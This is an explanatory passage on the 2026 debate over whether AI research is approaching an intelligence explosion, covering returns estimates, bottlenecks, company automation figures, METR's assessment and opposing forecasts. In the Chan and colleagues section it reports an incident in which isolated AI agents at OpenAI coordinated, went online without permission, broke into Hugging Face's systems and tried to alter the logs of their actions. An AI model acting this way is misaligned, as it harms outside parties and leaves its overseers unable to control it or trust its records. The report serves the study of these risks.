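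Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, to estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks. From the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, Tadepalli inferred that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If half the work needed people at first, three doublings would cut that to about 3%. After crediting just under half of this progress to software, Tadepalli estimated the returns to research on automating tasks at 3.45, far above the 1 needed for an explosion, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. On these figures, an explosion is more likely to fail because AI is too expensive to run than because it can't do enough of the work.

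Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are poor and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The model also assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. Choosing which idea to pursue, for example, may take an experienced researcher a minute and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

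A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article suggested the more direct approach of studying what stops AI from doing particular research jobs, such as its difficulty in learning continuously or from few examples. Companies could help by publishing detailed lists of research tasks, with a rating of how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated each one this way, but has published only the totals.

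### Data that a machine can check

Language models learned most of what they know from text people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers can generate training data by having a model make many attempts at a problem, checking the answers with a program, and training the model on the successful ones. The supply of this data depends mainly on compute. In biology, by contrast, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and gives an unclear result, so more AI researchers would produce more hypotheses but not necessarily more knowledge of which were right.

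An intelligence explosion could be lopsided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow progress, in which AI gets better mainly at optimising AI research, from broad progress on the tasks that matter to the wider economy. Recursive self-improvement could run quickly on narrow progress alone, at least for a while.

AI research itself looks like a favourable case, since an AI agent can change a training method and quickly see whether a small model improves. It is harder to check whether the change will also help the largest models, because that may take an experiment at near-frontier scale. If so, a shortage of compute would also limit how much reliable feedback the agent gets.

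Nobody knows how much of past software progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill think that if most of it came from data, an explosion would be somewhat less likely. But AI could also improve data, by filtering out errors or writing more varied problems. To separate the two contributions, Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments that train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data.

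### Training runs of three months

Training runs of three months or more would become a greater obstacle as progress accelerated. At the end of Chan and colleagues' 17 months, software efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks. By the time a three-month run finished, the best methods would be about 100 times as efficient as those it had started with. Runs would have to become much shorter, or progress would have to come from somewhere else.

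A developer can get round the delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, for example with better tools or further training on particular skills. It can also train new models faster, as Eth and Davidson considered, but an efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model better. If training becomes four times as efficient, the developer can produce an equally capable model in about three weeks, train a better one for the full three months, or train for half the time with twice the effective compute.

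Ord's analysis of generation time is the main theoretical work on this limit, and there is no direct evidence of how much the limit would slow progress. It would be most useful to know how much of a company's progress comes from entirely new training runs. If that share is small, a three-month wait matters much less.

### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's current overall strength, while people still do much of the work, rather than measuring each bottleneck separately. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself without more people or hardware if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of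 how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the loop has been getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon. Both percentages are rough. A shortage of compute or data could weaken the loop even after it passed the threshold.

AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would narrow the range for r more than anything else. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would together remove 24%.

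## Automated AI research in practice and the dispute of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research was being done by AI. Few of these figures measure how fast AI is improving, so people who accept them can still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is close.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detail. In its June essay, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the code it merged into its codebase. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure, for research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Each of the company's main figures measures something different:

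| Measure | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Lines merged into production code |
| Work done with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Share of research and development work |
| Code per engineer | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Lines per day, whatever their value |
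| Output with AI's help | About fourfold in March 2026 | Median guess of 130 research staff |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 | Sessions that a Claude model judged successful |
| Speeding up a small training program | About threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026 | One fixed task, on which a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold |

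The 80% figure is probably too low as a count of lines, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line and ordinary software generated some of the rest. The 52-fold result is less meaningful than it looks, because it depends on how much room for improvement the original program left.

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. Willison (2026) highlighted a chart of how coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, had changed the daily work of OpenAI's staff. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses such agents to train, evaluate and secure future models. These statements show that AI is used in almost every stage of the work, but not how much it speeds the work up.

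*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI also wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems. Anthropic had said in June that it was "not there yet". The two companies don't necessarily disagree, since Anthropic uses the term only for a fully autonomous loop.

### Why a share of work is not a speed-up

Anthropic's 26% could describe a team that AI has sped up or one that still does its original work at the same pace. Suppose that a research team completes 100 tasks a month, then sets AI agents to work on 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. AI now does 26% of the team's work, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. If the agents had instead taken over 26 of the original tasks, people could have spent the time saved on the other 74, and the team would have finished all 100 about 1.35 times as fast.

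Some of Claude's work clearly adds to what people would have done rather than replacing it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

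Counting lines of code has the same weakness. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, looked at Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer and noted that the rest of an engineer's job limits such a rise if it is a strict bottleneck. An engineer who spends half the day deciding what to build, and must do the same amount of deciding for each piece of code, can at most double the amount of code, even if writing it takes no time. Since the rise was eightfold, engineers must now be doing less of that other work per line.

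Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It says one limit on the gain was human review, which became the new bottleneck once Claude was writing more code.

The fourfold figure from the staff poll is closer to a measure of speed, but it is a guess. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a similar survey and concluded that the answers were weak evidence about overall risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions.

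### Research judgement

AI has improved fastest at work with a clear goal, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

Its most impressive research result comes from a project testing whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between a poor supervisor and a perfect one. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. That last limitation matters because a shortage of large experiments is one of the bottlenecks that could stop a software-driven explosion.

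Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It selected 129 real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and showed Claude only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

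Epoch AI ran a more independent test and published it in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch studies the AI industry and doesn't train leading models, so its tasks differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. If someone corrects its work, a model can also save a researcher a lot of time without meeting the standard for an employee. But the test shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

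Anthropic responds to doubts about Claude's judgement by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Most progress, it says, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, people could choose directions while AI did everything else, and research would still speed up considerably. Anthropic considers this the most likely near future. The supply of human judgement would still limit the pace, so this would not be a closed loop.

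### The statement by Chan and colleagues

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent statement that an intelligence explosion could be near. Its 22 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and the economist Anton Korinek, who is at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Others work at universities, policy institutes and Forethought.

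The company scientists know things that outsiders don't, but their employers benefit if people believe the products are this powerful. The paper is also not independent of its sources, because its co-authors include Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, and Davidson and Eth, who developed some of the theory it uses. However, the paper calls for rules that would constrain the companies.

It claims that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. After reviewing the estimates of r and the main bottlenecks, it concludes that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence. It says productivity gains "have not yet reached the threshold" for such an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

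They see three main dangers. AI could create threats faster than society can respond. For example, it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. A few people or states could use a lead in AI to escape the usual checks on power. And as people do less of the research, they could lose the chance and the skill to notice when something has gone wrong.

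The paper illustrates the third danger with an incident at OpenAI, which had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each meant to be isolated from the others. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that a company can lose track of a large automated workforce, though it is not evidence about how fast AI can improve.

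The paper asks governments to do three things:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report standard measures of automation and of AI progress. Independent evaluators might test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants.
- **Be able to slow it down.** Governments could limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period, prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres, and develop tools to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement.
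- **Prepare for the effects.** This includes emergency plans, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI.

The authors warn that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favourite.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam published a reply to such expectations in the same month. In essays from 2014, he had argued that minds get harder to design as they get better. He no longer disputes that AI helps to build AI, but he claims that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

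He grants that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. But real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does well, and he argues that the impressive figures for AI's output translate into much smaller improvements in AI itself. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the measured progress.

His strongest point is that keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, and no company can keep increasing its staff and computing power at such a rate forever. As this growth slows, AI may have to contribute much more just to keep progress at its present speed, let alone accelerate it.

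Naam predicts that AI will progress extremely rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be the next to do so.

### The number they disagree about

Chan and colleagues and Naam agree that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, but disagree about how far it is from doing so. Chan and colleagues support their statement about the threshold by citing Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that research productivity rises by about 9% per point on Epoch's index, short of the 15% needed. On those figures, the loop has to become about 1.7 times as strong, not five to ten times.

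Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model in a paper on the website of the Elasticity Institute, which is probably the same paper by Cunningham and colleagues. If his multiple applies to the same quantity, he is in effect assuming a gain of only 1.5 to 3% per point. A threshold of 15% means that each point takes about 15% more research than the last, so one can work out what would happen if a company stopped adding people and hardware:

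| Gain in research productivity per point | Pace of progress after ten more points |
|---|---|
| 15% (the threshold) | Unchanged |
| 9% (Cunningham and colleagues) | 59% of the starting pace |
| 3% (a fifth of the threshold) | 33% |
| 1.5% (a tenth of the threshold) | 29% |

Progress slows down on both sides' estimates, but a modest improvement in AI's usefulness would bring only the first loop to the threshold.

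Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a 2026 note for METR that the relationship between better AI models and faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of their economic model. They call their estimates a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One reason for the uncertainty is that nobody knows how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, but guesses that five times would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold speed-up would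 make progress 1.8 times as fast under the fivefold estimate and 1.3 times as fast under the 40-fold one. The post's title also suggests doubt about whether staff were really four times as productive.

### Twice the earlier pace

Between August and October 2026, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of relying on productivity estimates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

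METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

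Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Such estimates also depend on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic had little data from after the change. If the new trend began with the model Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with the next version, Opus 4.6, growth had risen by a factor of 4.28.

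Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That speedup began roughly when developers started training models to reason at length. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the more recent acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI's help. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI would account for a rise of about 70%.

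METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic's reason was to protect confidential information that could help other developers. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. This supports Chan and colleagues' request for compulsory reporting, since a company that volunteers access can also decide what the public sees.

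Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

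The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that even the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

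METR's finding weakens Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration, which he made before outsiders had seen these data. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because even a loop well short of that can double the pace of progress while the company keeps adding people and hardware. Testing Naam's figure would require knowing whether the pace keeps rising when the company stops adding them.

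### AI 2027 against the measurements

The best-known takeoff forecast of these years is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional company that automates its own research. In early 2026 AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By the end of that year AI can double the pace of progress, and in January 2027 a new model triples it. In March 2027 an AI outperforms the best human programmers, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

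These multiples can't be compared directly with METR's because they cover only progress in algorithms, which the scenario took to be about half of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more compute. For AI to raise the total pace by 70%, it would have to make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. That is slightly ahead of the scenario, which has a factor of two at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. But if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, the same calculation gives about 1.6, which the scenario had reached early in the year.

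The length of the tasks that AI can complete is weaker evidence of acceleration. According to Anthropic, its models could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Task length rose 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so the doubling time across these three models lengthened from under three months to four. The measurements are rough, and METR is running out of tasks that are long enough for its tests. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, managed tasks of at least 16 hours.

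So far, *AI 2027* has been roughly right about how much AI would speed up research by late 2026. Its boldest prediction is that the speed-up will grow from threefold to an explosion during 2027.

### How people changed their forecasts

METR's report surprised many people who follow the subject most closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

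Cotra wrote that simple extrapolation now implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. The dispute about returns is over whether it will. A doubling in the rate of progress would lead to further acceleration if each gain in AI brings a larger gain in research speed. Otherwise, progress may stay at twice the old rate.

Paul Christiano, who had been the leading defender of gradual takeoff, made the most striking change to his forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI might take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until safety and security had improved. His change of view deserves weight because he had argued for so long against sudden jumps, but it is a judgement about the same partly hidden evidence and adds no new measurement.

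The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered, among other objections, one from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw no sign of this. Patel agreed that a model like GPT-6 could not take over all office work. But he argued that AI research is unusually well suited to automation because the work is digital and feedback is quick, so it could speed up well before most other jobs do.

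Others still expect friction to prevent an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to building their successors, but thinks that each additional agent and chip will bring more waste and repetition. He expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

Noah Smith, who had published Naam's essay, called himself agnostic about the intelligence explosion and doubted that it mattered much in practice. He wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without one. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he went further and questioned whether the debate about AI safety should centre on recursive self-improvement. He may be right that an explosion matters little to the long-run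 power of AI, but a takeoff of one year would still leave governments much less time than one of 14 years to do what Chan and colleagues ask of them.
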